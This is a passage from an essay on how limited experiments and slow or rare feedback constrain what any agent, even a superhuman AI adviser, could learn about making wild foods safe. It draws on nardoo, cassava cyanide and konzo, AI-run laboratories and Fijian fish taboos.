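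Language models may also do well on such questions by recalling published answers rather than reasoning. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) tested frontier models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on LD50 values (the dose that kills half the animals in a test). It found signs that many of the models were retrieving published values digit by digit. Such recall helps with a known poison but not with a compound that nobody has tested.

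All these models must first be given the compound. Tox21 entries receive each structure as a line of text that encodes its atoms and bonds. *ToxReason* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can trace the biological steps by which a chemical causes harm, also starts with the chemical. The men at Cooper Creek had a bag of spore cases and did not know what compounds were in them.

Thiaminase would be a poor match for these models even if the adviser had its structure. Tox21 covers small molecules, and thiaminase is a protein about 100,000 times as heavy as a hydrogen atom. It also does its damage indirectly, over days or weeks, by removing a vitamin from food, which an LD50 measures poorly. Better toxicity models would help more with poisons like ptaquiloside, once an instrument had found them.

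### With a field laboratory

A laboratory could settle the question of heat in a day. Chemists measure thiamine by turning it into a compound that glows under ultraviolet light, and *Use of thiaminase I in the determination of thiamine in biological materials* describes a quick version that works on crude extracts. The adviser could ask the men to stir a known amount of thiamine into wet nardoo flour, wait, and measure how much remained. It could then compare the results for raw flour, boiled porridge, thin paste and cake baked in the ashes.

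The AI would run this test only if it already suspected thiaminase. A general chemical survey of the plant might list hundreds of compounds without showing that one of them, a protein, destroys a vitamin. The laboratory is most useful to an adviser who already has the short list of dangers known from bracken and can check each in turn. Similarly, burning a dried sample would show how much energy nardoo contains, but not how much of that energy a man could get from eating it.

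Measuring the enzyme would also leave some doubt about its effect on a person. Chick, Eggleston and McCleary (1979), in *The Epidemiology of Nardoo Poisoning in Sheep*, investigated an outbreak on 13 properties in New South Wales, where 2,200 of 57,000 sheep had died. They fed chickens a mixture of growing nardoo, ordinary feed and various amines, and the birds showed signs of thiamine deficiency within eight to ten days. But their trials also showed that thiaminase caused the disease only in combination with amines, and that some amines brought it on more readily than others. To predict the effect on the explorers, the adviser would have to know what else they were eating.

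The laboratory's chemicals might help the men more than its measurements. The test requires pure thiamine, and one gram would give three men the recommended amount for nearly eight months. On the first day, the adviser could have them inject some, in case the enzyme destroyed it in the gut. Vets treat affected sheep by injection, and in one group 16 of 22 recovered after a single dose. The adviser could then recommend whichever preparation had left the least enzyme. That would deal with beriberi, but thiamine supplies no energy, and starving men would still need far more food.

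## How many experiments it would take when results are quick, safe and clear

A field laboratory could compare four preparations of nardoo in a day, but a processing recipe can have far more than four versions. Suppose making a food safe takes ten steps, each with four options. There are then 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible recipes. If exactly one works and all are equally likely beforehand, finding it takes 20 bits of information, because 4^10 equals 2^20. A bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

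Even if every trial also gave an accurate result the same day and harmed nobody, the search could take 20 trials or half a million, depending on how much each trial revealed.

### From 20 trials to half a million

The search is short if each result rules out half of the remaining recipes. A chemist might have a test that shows whether the right soaking time is one of the two shorter options or the two longer ones, whatever happens in the other nine steps. Two such tests identify the right option for a step, so 20 identify the whole recipe. No amount of intelligence can guarantee success in 19 tests, because 19 yes-or-no results have only 524,288 possible combinations, and there are twice as many recipes.

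Some trials give a measurement instead, such as how much poison is left in the food. If the share of poison each step removes doesn't depend on how the cook does the other steps, the party can make one version as a baseline and then change one step at a time. With ten steps and three alternatives for each, this takes 31 runs, including the baseline. The party then combines the best option from every step.

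This shortcut can fail if the steps affect one another. For example, ash might help only in flour that is already wet. The party would need at least 436 runs to measure how the options work both alone and in pairs.

The search is hopeless if only the complete recipe brings any benefit. A recipe with nine steps right then looks the same as one with none right, so the party can only try recipes one by one. On average, it finds the right one halfway through the list, after about 524,000 trials. The first trial yields, on average, about a fifty-thousandth of a bit of information.

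| What the trials reveal | Trials needed | Time for three people doing one trial each per day |
|---|---|---|
| Which half of the remaining recipes contains the right one | 20 | 7 days |
| The effect of each step, if steps work independently | 31 | 11 days |
| The effect of each step and each pair of steps | At least 436 | 21 weeks |
| Only whether the complete recipe works | About 524,000 on average | About 480 years |

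Many foods would probably take fewer trials than the last row of the table shows, because more than one recipe works. If four of the ten steps make no difference, 256 recipes are safe, and blind search finds one of them after about 4,080 trials on average. Nardoo may be one of these foods, since its traditional recipes differ so much, unless the rest of the diet protected people.

### How intelligence shortens the search

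An intelligent agent can reduce the number of trials it needs by choosing tests whose results it cannot predict. A test that is almost certain to fail teaches very little when it does fail. Self-driving laboratories, which combine robots with software that chooses the experiments, make this choice automatically. According to the survey *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), one common method is Bayesian optimisation. The software fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict the result of each untried recipe, with a margin of uncertainty. It then picks recipes that look promising or whose predicted results are very uncertain.

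Better starting guesses can reduce the number of trials even further. If general chemistry rules out two of the four options at every step, only 1,024 recipes remain, and blind search takes about 512 trials on average. Starting from a working recipe is better still. Even when only the complete recipe brings any benefit, someone who has it can leave out each step in turn and learn in ten trials which steps matter, unless two steps do the same job.

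But if the agent rules out the correct option at even one step, it can test all 1,024 remaining recipes without finding the one that works. For example, an adviser who was sure that baking makes nardoo safe might test many kinds of baked cake without finding a safe one.

Even a superhuman AI cannot learn more from a test than its results contain. If the only result is whether a man feels ill, the AI and Wills can each learn at most one bit from it. But a better observer could notice more results, and an AI might have learned more from Wills's slow pulse than he did.

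### Parallel trials, pooled tests and substitutes for people

The 31 runs that change one step at a time do not depend on each other's results, so a laboratory with 31 dishes could do them all at once. This would save time but would not reduce the number of trials. Molecule.one's *How Did a Startup End Up Running World's Largest Microliter-Scale HTE Reaction* (2025) describes a chemistry laboratory that was running 12,000 tiny reactions a week. Even at that rate, 524,000 trials would take 44 weeks.

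If the results are noisy, varying all ten steps together helps. In a balanced set of 64 recipes, each option for each step appears in 16. Averaging the results of those 16 gives a steadier estimate than a single run, and every run contributes to the estimates for all ten steps.

Pooled tests save trials when the party is looking for one harmful item among many harmless ones. Suppose one of 64 wild plants contains a poison that the party can detect with a chemical test. The party numbers the plants from 0 to 63, writes each number as six binary digits, and makes six mixtures. The first mixture contains a little of every plant whose first digit is 1, the second a little of every plant whose second digit is 1, and so on. A mixture tests positive only if the poisonous plant is in it, so reading each positive as 1 and each negative as 0 gives that plant's number. Testing the plants one at a time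 could take 63 tests.

The method works only if the test can still detect the poison when other plants dilute it. It also can't find the one safe way to prepare a poisonous food, because a mixture of one safe batch and many unsafe ones is unsafe.

A party can also test food on animals, which spares people and allows many trials at once. But animals may react differently from people, and nardoo trials gave different results even between chickens and sheep. Burke's party had shot its last camel, so the men would have had to catch test animals and feed them.

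Chemical tests, or assays, are faster and need only a pinch of food. They can also show partial progress. A man's health might improve only when nearly all the enzyme is gone, so nine correct steps would seem useless. An assay would show how much enzyme each step removes, which could cut the search from half a million trials to 31. However, it would not reveal dangers it does not measure. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, similarly notes that automated laboratories are limited to what their sensors detect, and that a language model can obtain a correct measurement and still give an unsupported explanation for it.

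### AI-run laboratories

In several recent projects, AI systems have searched for recipes under conditions close to these ideal ones. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to make protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, which uses the machinery of cells without growing living ones. The test protein glows green, so a light reading after about 20 hours showed how much each mixture had made. Each plate held 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each.

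The copies were necessary because identical mixtures gave different yields. Early on, the variation on some plates was above 40 per cent, and staff had to change several stock solutions to reduce it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) explains that single experiments in biology are noisy and that it takes many trials to see a pattern. In the last round, for example, the median protein yield of mixtures with spermidine, a cheap ingredient, was nearly twice that of mixtures without it. Those mixtures may have differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not prove that spermidine caused the whole difference.

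GPT-5 designed its first 7,502 mixtures from general knowledge, without seeing any examples. Costs and yields improved sharply in the fourth round. By then the model had received internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record, and staff had improved the DNA and the cell extract. With so many changes at once, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the model's own experiments.

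Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, used far fewer experiments and depended more on its starting guesses. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin searched about 550 papers, decided to look for drugs that help retinal cells clear away debris, and ranked 30 candidates. People tested the top five by counting how many tiny beads the cells swallowed in three hours. One drug worked, and Robin used the results to propose more, including ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug that worked better.

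Robin's success depended heavily on published research. One of the papers it found had already reported that the drug from the first round increases swallowing by retinal cells. Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased swallowing 7.5-fold, but a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Neither figure shows whether the drug would improve a patient's sight.

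A third project shows how one shared mistake can waste hundreds of trials. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* describes how Google's Gemini 4 and Molecule.one's chemistry AI, Maria, looked for a new way to join two common building blocks of drugs. Their first 384 experiments largely failed. Chemists then discovered that nearly all of them contained two incompatible ingredients, a problem neither they nor the AI had foreseen. Because of this shared flaw, the team learned little more than it would have from a handful of trials. One experiment that left out one of the two ingredients worked, and the team built the next round on it.

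In that project, Maria planned the 384 experiments in half an hour, but running them and analysing the results took six days, according to IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, a Chinese news report. With the same robots, a much faster mind could have saved most of the half-hour but little of the six days.

| | GPT-5 and Ginkgo | Robin | Gemini 4 and Maria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 29,527 mixtures, most in four copies | 15 drug candidates, plus a follow-up study of gene activity | 384, then 96, then 7 |
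| Rounds | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Elapsed time | 6 months | 2.5 months, including building Robin | 31 days |
| Result | Cost per gram of protein fell from $698 to $422 | A new candidate treatment, tested in cells | 37 of 96 reactions worked, then 6 of 7 |
| Human help | Wrote the robots' protocols, prepared materials, improved the DNA and cell extract | Carried out all the physical experiments | Adjusted the plan, found the incompatible ingredients, ran checks |

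*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) reports the time for Robin, and Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* reports the 31 days.

These results are good evidence that AI systems can already choose useful experiments and that their guesses are often sound. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes an earlier project with Maria in which GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of research proposals. Chemists picked four of the highest-ranked for testing, and three held up. Some of that success was probably due to the chemists' choice, not just the model.

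### What a stranded party lacks

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey, points out that laboratories already have instruments, protocols, measurements and experts to compare the results with. An adviser at Cooper Creek would have had only three hungry men and a pounding stone to work with.

The most obvious difference is that the party could run far fewer trials than Ginkgo. Each of Ginkgo's mixtures was 20 microlitres, less than a drop of water. To test a way of preparing nardoo on a man, the party would have to feed him whole meals of it, and collecting and pounding that much was already most of the men's work. Three men could compare at most three diets at a time, and with only one man on each diet, they could not average out differences between the men.

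The laboratories could also tolerate mistakes. An error in GPT-5's code left only two sugars in the wells of one plate, so the mixtures made no protein and the project lost that plate, one of 480. A similar error in preparing food could kill the person who ate it.

The Ginkgo robots also measured protein, the project's actual goal, within a day or so. The explorers wanted to be strong enough to walk in a month's time, and they had no instrument to measure that. They also couldn't send for supplies, whereas when GPT-5 suggested more than 20 additional ingredients, staff bought the ones that were available.

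Even a more intelligent AI would need people to do the physical work. The research roadmap *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) notes that the systems with the most independent reasoning still rely on people to carry out physical experiments. An AI adviser at Cooper Creek would have relied on people who were getting weaker every day.

Conditions were fairly good, however, for studying how to gather more food, because a man can see within an hour how full his bag is. One man could pick nardoo spore cases by hand while another swept them up with a grass broom and the third fished. An adviser could then estimate how much energy each had brought in and change one detail at a time, such as the place, the tool or the time of day. Two one-hour trials a day for each man would make 168 trials in the four weeks before the camel meat ran out. That is more than five times the 31 runs for a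 ten-step method, so the men could repeat each trial. They would have to do this with fishing, because a good catch may be luck.

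## Slow feedback

Testing nardoo as food would take much longer than testing ways to gather it, because any harm might not show for weeks. Feedback delay is the time between an action and the first observable sign of whether it was harmful or useful. An agent with time T and feedback delay L can run at most T/L experiments one after another, rounded down.

Sixty-eight days passed between the explorers' return to the depot and Wills's last journal entry. If a bad diet takes 30 days to show its effects, that was enough time for two rounds of testing, or one if we count from the day King found the plant. Thinking faster changes neither the time available nor the delay before the effects appear. A person who needed three days to interpret each result and plan the next trial would take 33 days per round and could still complete two rounds, as many as an AI that did the planning in a second.

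Testing several diets at once allows more trials but not more rounds. Even the shortest search in the ideal laboratory needs 20 trials, which would take three men seven rounds, or 210 days. A man weakened by the first diet would also start the second one ill, so nobody could be sure which diet caused his later symptoms.

To get more rounds, the agent needs an early measure, which is a signal it can measure soon after an action and use in place of a later consequence. Bitter cassava is a hard test of this approach because it begins to taste and feel safe long before its worst effects appear.

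### How cassava poisons people

Cassava, or manioc, is a tropical shrub with starchy roots. It grows on poor soil and survives drought, and its roots keep in the ground until a family needs them. Chen and Wu (2024), in *Children’s cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide*, report that more than 600 million people rely on its bitter varieties. Many farmers prefer these varieties, although they are more poisonous. *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop* reports that they give the Tukanoan people of the north-west Amazon higher yields. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* (Banea, Bradbury and colleagues, 2015) reports that villagers grow them because thieves take the sweet kind.

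The poison starts as linamarin, a sugar joined to a group of atoms that contains cyanide. The plant stores linamarin inside its cells and keeps linamarase, the enzyme that breaks it down, in the cell walls. Grating or chewing the root brings them together. The enzyme removes the sugar and leaves acetone cyanohydrin, which splits into acetone and hydrogen cyanide, a gas that stops cells from using oxygen.

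Cooks make cassava safe by letting this reaction run before the meal. They crush or soak the root so that the enzyme reaches the linamarin, then wash the products away or let the gas escape. Boiling the root too early leaves much of the linamarin intact, because heat stops the enzyme. An adviser who had learned from nardoo to destroy the enzyme first would therefore make the wrong choice with cassava.

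Fresh bitter cassava roots often contain 100 to 500 milligrams of potential cyanide per kilogram, according to *Tropical Plantains, Tubers, and Roots*, while the international limit for cassava flour is 10. To meet that limit, a recipe for the most poisonous roots has to remove at least 98 per cent. Crushing and sun-drying removes 96 to 99 per cent, according to figures in *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava*. If the roots lost no weight as they dried, that would leave 20 milligrams per kilogram in a poor batch and 5 in a good one.

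Badly processed cassava can cause acute poisoning, with vomiting, dizziness and a racing heart, usually four to six hours after it is eaten (Nzwalo and Cliff 2011, *Konzo*). Konzo, an irreversible paralysis of the legs, follows several weeks of eating little but high-cyanide cassava. It then sets in within days, sometimes after a long walk. Across eight studies, Banea and colleagues found that about 67 per cent of patients could walk without a stick, 26 per cent needed one or two, and 7 per cent could not walk. Children over three and women of childbearing age are the most vulnerable.

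The body gets rid of most cyanide by turning it into thiocyanate, which leaves in the urine. This requires sulphur from dietary protein, and cassava supplies very little. The physician Hans Rosling notes that cyanide in the blood reflects only the last few hours' exposure. Damage or a shortage of sulphur, rather than the cyanide itself, therefore presumably builds up over weeks. Researchers still do not know exactly how cyanide harms the nerves.

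### Bitterness as a warning

Tukanoan women scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink and leave the starch and fibre for two days before baking them. All this takes about a quarter of their day. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) quotes a passage in which Henrich imagines a Tukanoan mother who drops the steps that seem unnecessary. Boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents vomiting, so she concludes that her shorter recipe works, but her family falls ill years or decades later.

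A reader's comment, *Manioc poisoning in Africa vs. indigenous Amazonian cultures*, objects that acute poisoning appears within hours, so people can easily tell manioc is dangerous. That is true of the raw root, but the imagined mother has already removed enough cyanide to prevent acute poisoning. The comment is right, however, that the harm need not take decades. Konzo takes weeks to appear, and someone keeping careful records of a whole village might link it to manioc.

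Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, offer a different reason why Tukanoan cooks keep the last step, a two-day wait. Darna Dufour, who had measured the cyanide at each stage, told them that the wait makes the bread more like sourdough and improves its texture, and that people prefer it that way. The wait also takes no effort. Mercier and Morin concede that the Tukanoans may like the taste because they grew up with it. Either way, taste would have given them an early sign of safety, since the bread they liked was also safer. A newcomer who had never eaten the bread could not have used taste this way.

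Bitterness may also last longer than Henrich suggests. *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages* (Nhassico, Bradbury and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier field test in Mozambique of an extra step that removes cyanide from flour. Porridge made from the treated flour lacked the bitter flavour of ordinary porridge. The usual recipe had therefore left enough bitterness to taste, but people who had always eaten slightly bitter porridge had little reason to treat it as a warning.

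### Cassava without the recipe

Nweke writes in *The Cassava Transformation in Africa* that Portuguese traders brought cassava from Brazil to Africa in the sixteenth century. Henrich dates its arrival in West Africa to the start of the seventeenth. *Introduction and diffusion of cassava in Africa* (Carter, Fresco and colleagues, 1997) credits Africans with spreading it inland from the Portuguese settlements. Henrich treats cassava's move to Africa as a natural test of whether people can easily work out for themselves how to remove the plant's cyanide. The South American recipe for doing so didn't come with the plant, and hundreds of years later chronic cyanide poisoning is still a serious problem in Africa. He adds that some African groups did develop effective recipes, which have spread slowly.

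The agricultural organisation ECHO reproduces an account in which the missing recipe is less to blame. Some communities probably began with sweet cassava varieties, for which sun-drying was good enough. When farmers replaced these with more productive bitter ones, sun-drying left too much cyanide in the food. This probably happened in many parts of East Africa. The cooks had years of evidence that their method was safe, and the first clear sign that it no longer was could come weeks after the change.

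Elsewhere people knew how to process cassava but cut the process short. Soaking the roots for three or four days removes the cyanide, but in Congolese villages with konzo, families often soaked them for only one or two. Rosling was a district doctor in Mozambique during an outbreak in 1981. In a passage quoted by a reader of Mercier and Morin's essay, he recalls that the harvest had failed and the government was paying record prices for processed cassava. Farmers sold all they had, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the fields. Everyone knew that cassava needed three days of processing, so nobody had seen what happened when people skipped it.

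The delay also makes it easy to blame the wrong cause. By the time someone's legs fail, the meals responsible are weeks in the past, and a long walk may be the most recent unusual event. Health workers first blamed a virus for the 1981 outbreak, which paralysed more than a thousand people. In the Congo, they mistook some cases of konzo for polio. The name konzo comes from a fetish that hunters used to weaken the legs of trapped animals, and people thought the disease was a punishment for misusing the fetish.

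Hoffman, in *Reason isn't magic*, objects that people who use cassava to show the limits of reason have picked a case where reason would struggle to notice the harm. He adds that they leave out everyone whom an easy crop saved from hunger. Both points are fair. Papers published up to 2009 reported 6,788 cases of konzo, although one unofficial estimate for 2000 was at least 100,000. Even badly processed cassava may have saved more lives than it ruined. Most foods are much easier to learn about than cassava, but a stranger cannot tell in advance which ones are not.

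### Measuring cyanide instead of waiting for paralysis

Researchers now use two cheap tests to detect cyanide from cassava without waiting for konzo to appear. One tests flour with paper treated with picrate, a yellow compound that turns brown as it reacts with hydrogen cyanide. A ten-shade chart converts the colour into a cyanide content between 0 and 800 milligrams per kilogram. A similar kit measures thiocyanate in urine, which Rosling says reflects the cyanide a person has taken in over the last few days. Nhassico and colleagues consider children with more than 350 micromoles per litre to be at risk of konzo.

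The flour test shows how much cyanide a recipe leaves behind. The urine test also picks up cyanide from other foods and can show whether families are using the recipe. If we assume a rough delay for each sign, the formula gives very different numbers of rounds in the explorers' 68 days.

| Sign | Assumed delay | Rounds in 68 days |
|---|---|---|
| Cyanide in flour | 1 day | 68 |
| Thiocyanate in urine | 3 days | 22 |
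| Konzo | 30 days | 2 |
| Impaired learning in a child | A year or more | 0 |

The extra step from the Mozambique field test is now known as the wetting method. A cook puts flour in a bowl, marks its level with a knife and stirs in water. The level drops at first, and she adds water until the flour is back at the mark. She spreads the wet flour on a mat in a layer no more than a centimetre thick and leaves it for two hours in the sun or five in the shade. The remaining linamarin breaks down and releases hydrogen cyanide, which escapes into the air. She then makes porridge as usual.

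The Italian doctor Trolli first described konzo in the Belgian Congo in the 1930s. Researchers gathered evidence linking it to cyanide after the 1981 outbreak and field-tested the wetting method in 2005, about seventy years after Trolli's description. They spent very little of that time waiting for experiments to finish. Konzo affects the poorest people in the remotest areas, and health authorities often paid little attention to outbreaks. A superhuman AI with access to patients and their food could probably have avoided most of the delay.

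Once cyanide was suspected, a good chemist could have worked out the wetting method from how linamarin breaks down and checked it with a picrate kit. Coming to suspect cyanide was harder, because people had to become paralysed before anyone could ask what they had been eating.

Even then, investigators could sometimes compare people who had already been eating different diets for years, instead of starting a new trial and waiting. Banea and colleagues note that in outbreaks in Mozambique, Tanzania and the Congo, people of the same ethnic group living only five kilometres away had almost no konzo. Many of them had fish from the sea or a lake, or animals from the forest.

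### Trials in the Congo and Mozambique

The first village programme against konzo began in 2010 in Kay Kalenge, a Congolese village with 34 cases. Women used the wetting method daily, and nobody developed konzo in the following 18 months. The women were still using the method more than a year after the programme ended, and women in three neighbouring villages had learned it by word of mouth.

Banea and colleagues then took the method to six more Congolese villages. In each village, they trained 10 to 12 leading women, who trained the others. They also gave every woman a basin, a knife and a mat. A committee in each village checked that households kept using the method. Nhassico and colleagues ran a similar programme in three villages in northern Mozambique.

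| | Six villages, DR Congo | Three villages, Mozambique |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | September 2013 to July 2014 | September 2012 to August 2014 |
| Population | 4,588 | 6,190 |
| People with konzo at the start | 144 | 77 |
| Average cyanide in flour, mg/kg | From 19–41 to 8–12 | From 17–64 to 9–25 |
| Children with high urinary thiocyanate | From 17–48% to 0–8% | From 6–52% to 0–17% |
| Households using the method | 68–94% | 30–40% in two villages, fewer in the third |

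The ranges run from the lowest village to the highest. The Congolese programme cost $75,000, or about $16 a person.

No new cases of konzo appeared in the six Congolese villages during the programme. In 2013, 29 people there had developed the disease, the most in any year on record. The result is encouraging, but there were no untreated villages to compare with, and konzo comes in outbreaks, so some months without new cases could be luck. The fall in thiocyanate is stronger evidence that the method reduced people's exposure. The final samples came from July, the peak of the cassava season, when levels would normally be high.

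The results were weaker in Mozambique. Fewer households used the method, and some of the improvement may have come from changes in the weather or the harvest. Nhassico and colleagues put the low uptake down to a lack of incentive. There had been very few new cases since a drought in 2005, so women could not see what the extra work was preventing. But they would need the method most in the next drought, when cassava would make two to four times as much linamarin as usual.

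### When an early measure misleads

An early measure is only useful if it predicts the late outcome, and someone has to wait for that outcome at least once to find out. Banea and colleagues tried to establish the connection for konzo with an equation:

%K = 0.06 × %T + 0.035 × %M

Here %K is the percentage of villagers with konzo, %T is the percentage of children with high urinary thiocyanate, and %M is a malnutrition score based on what affected households ate. In Mutombo, 48 per cent of children had high thiocyanate and the malnutrition score was 70, so the equation predicts that 5.3 per cent of villagers had konzo. The true figure was 2.0 per cent. Banea and colleagues suggest that Mutombo had less konzo than predicted because it had a health centre and clean water. The equation fits the other five villages reasonably well, but this is weak support because the equation has two adjustable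 numbers and there are only six villages.

Ranking the villages by urinary thiocyanate alone would have put them in almost the reverse order of their konzo rates. Mutombo had the most children with high levels but the least konzo, so a health worker who used the urine results to decide where to send help first would have started with the least affected village. Kinkamba had the fewest children with high levels (17 per cent) and the most konzo (5.2 per cent). This does not show that cyanide is harmless, partly because the konzo figures include cases going back to 1954, while the urine samples came from a single visit.

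Baguma, Malembaka and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Konzo Risk Factors in Three Areas Differently Affected by Spastic Paraparesis*, found a similar problem when they compared 11 young konzo patients with 134 people of similar age without the disease. Using a lower threshold of 100 micromoles per litre, they found high thiocyanate in nine of the patients, but also in half of the healthy group from the same district and in 63 per cent of those tested on the island of Idjwi, where nobody has reported a case of konzo. Malnutrition separated the groups better, affecting nine of the 11 patients but only 30 per cent of their healthy neighbours. The sample of patients is small, but the result fits the chemistry, since well-fed people have more sulphur to dispose of cyanide.

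The same chemistry could make the urine test least reliable for the people in most danger. The body needs sulphur to turn cyanide into thiocyanate, so a badly malnourished child might produce less thiocyanate from the same amount of cyanide while suffering more harm.

Konzo turned out to be only part of the damage. Children in affected areas who do not have the disease still do worse on cognitive tests than children elsewhere. In a study of Congolese households used by Chen and Wu, each extra milligram of cyanide per kilogram of flour was associated with a loss of 0.19 points on a scale equivalent to IQ. Typical flour in the country contains about 12.5 milligrams per kilogram, which gives an estimated loss of 2.37 points. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on a correlation from one study and its margin of error extends to zero.

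The World Health Organization's estimate of the disease burden from cassava cyanide counted only konzo. If Chen and Wu's straight-line relationship holds at low doses, even flour at the official limit of 10 milligrams per kilogram would lower a child's score by about 1.9 points. The wetting method would still prevent a loss of 5.7 points by cutting the cyanide from 41 to 11 milligrams per kilogram. But an agent that aimed only to prevent konzo could stop improving its recipe once there were no new cases of paralysis, without noticing that the food was still harming children.

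## Rare and irreversible hazards

Konzo appears late, but if enough villagers live on badly processed cassava, some will fall ill. Other dangers, called rare hazards, can go unnoticed because they cause harm in only a small share of exposures. A trap is a state that an agent cannot recover from, such as death or permanent injury.

The harm from a rare hazard can be reversible. Some reef fish poison people only occasionally, and most victims recover. Irreversible harm can also come from a common hazard, such as drinking only seawater. This kills everyone who keeps doing it, so a group of castaways would need only one death to learn to avoid it. Sea ice that looks sound is harder to learn about, because it usually holds but can kill when it gives way.

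### What safe trials can rule out

Suppose a food makes people ill at a fraction p of meals, and that each meal is independent of the others. The chance that one meal is safe is 1 − p, and the chance that n meals in a row are safe is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest risk that n safe meals leave reasonably possible, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 safe meals, the risk could still be as high as 3 per cent, and ruling out a 1 per cent risk takes about 300 safe meals.

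Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used the rule to warn surgeons who were reporting perfect safety records for keyhole operations. None of the published series included an injury to a major blood vessel that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. But the smallest series could not rule out a rate of 12 such injuries per 100 operations, and the largest could not rule out 4 per 1,000.

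The approximation 3/n works well only above about 30 trials, so a party of three needs the exact formula, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| What three people have done without harm | Safe exposures | Largest risk not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Each ate the food once | 3 | 63% |
| Each ate it once a day for four weeks | 84 | 3.5% |
| Each ate it once a day for 68 days | 204 | 1.5% |
| Each ate it once a day for 100 days | 300 | 1.0% |

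These figures overstate the party's evidence because they count each person's meal as a separate trial. If only some individual fish are poisonous and the three people share one fish a day, they get only 28 trials in four weeks, and a risk of 10 per cent per fish remains possible.

If the danger is real, the party finds out only when it strikes someone. If each meal carries a 1 per cent risk of death, there is a 95 per cent chance that one of the three will die within 300 meals. A superhuman AI would have no more safe meals to learn from than Wills had. It could do better only if the danger gave some warning, as ice does when it cracks before it breaks.

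### The hot stove effect

A few trials can also make a learner too fearful. Fujikawa, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, retells Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never again jump on any stove, hot or cold. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, offered this hot stove effect as another explanation of why people and organisations seem to avoid risk and resist change.

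The effect arises because people repeat choices that turn out well and avoid those that turn out badly. Someone who overrates a food keeps eating it and discovers the mistake, but someone who gets sick after a first meal of mussels, perhaps for an unrelated reason, gives them up and never learns that they were safe.

The bias remains even if the learner cuts down on the food instead of giving it up. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example of an option whose results have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average is positive or once more if it is negative. A first average of +1 typically shrinks to about 1/6 after the ten extra tries, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to about −2/3 after the single extra try. Over many learners, the final average is −0.14, and 59 per cent of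 them underestimate the option.

Better reasoning removes only part of the bias. Denrell also considers learners who update their beliefs perfectly and allow for sample size. Their beliefs are correct on average, but if they sample more after good results, more than half still end up too pessimistic, while a minority are too optimistic by a larger amount.

Stopping after one bad result can still be sensible. Trying the mussels again is a reasonable gamble if the worst outcome is a night of vomiting, but not if it is death. However, a hungry party has less to eat each time it gives up a food that is safe. One solution is to draw on the experience of many more people.

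### Fish taboos on Yasawa Island

Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, studied a rare hazard, ciguatera, in three villages on Yasawa Island, Fiji, where reef fish are the main source of protein. Ciguatera is the most common kind of fish poisoning. Its toxins come from a microscopic organism that lives among seaweed on the reef. They build up along the food chain and usually reach dangerous levels only in large fish, often predators. Victims suffer vomiting, diarrhoea and tingling skin, and cold water can feel burning hot. In the villages, the acute symptoms lasted about a week and milder ones about a month. Ciguatera seldom kills adults, but the toxins can harm a foetus and can reach a baby through breast milk.

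The fish poison is invisible, and *Local and Traditional Ecological Knowledge of Fish Poisoning in Fiji* (Lako, Naisilisili and colleagues, 2023) notes that cooking does not destroy it. Most fish of the suspect species are harmless, according to Henrich and Henrich's *Electronic Supplementary Information (ESM) for The Evolution of Cultural Adaptations* (2010). Villagers therefore eat them regularly and prize moray eels and turtles.

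Pregnant women are the exception. Interviewers asked 70 mothers about a list of 17 foods, and about nine in ten said that moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle were taboo in pregnancy. Fewer than one in 20 said so of staples such as yams and cassava. Most women had also named red snapper as taboo before they saw the list. The taboos match the danger well. Villagers blamed barracuda, red snapper, rock cod and moray eel for most of their recent poisonings, and the same four are the worst carriers according to the medical literature. During breastfeeding, when women need more food, many drop the taboos on shark and turtle, which are the least toxic of the forbidden animals.

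Women also reported fewer poisonings while the taboos applied. The rate was 7 per cent a year in the rest of their adult lives, 4.3 per cent in pregnancy and 2.7 per cent during breastfeeding. Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that this does not prove the taboos work. Almost every woman observed them, so there was no group of taboo-breakers to compare them with. Many women also avoid fish altogether in early pregnancy because the smell disgusts them, which could lower the rate in pregnancy but not during breastfeeding, when women crave fish.

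The same figures show that a woman could learn little from her own pregnancies. The women had spent an average of 2.7 years pregnant. Without any taboos, at the ordinary rate of 7 per cent a year, a woman pregnant for that long would have had less than one chance in five of being poisoned in that time. If she was poisoned, she would still have had to connect the fish with whatever happened to the baby.

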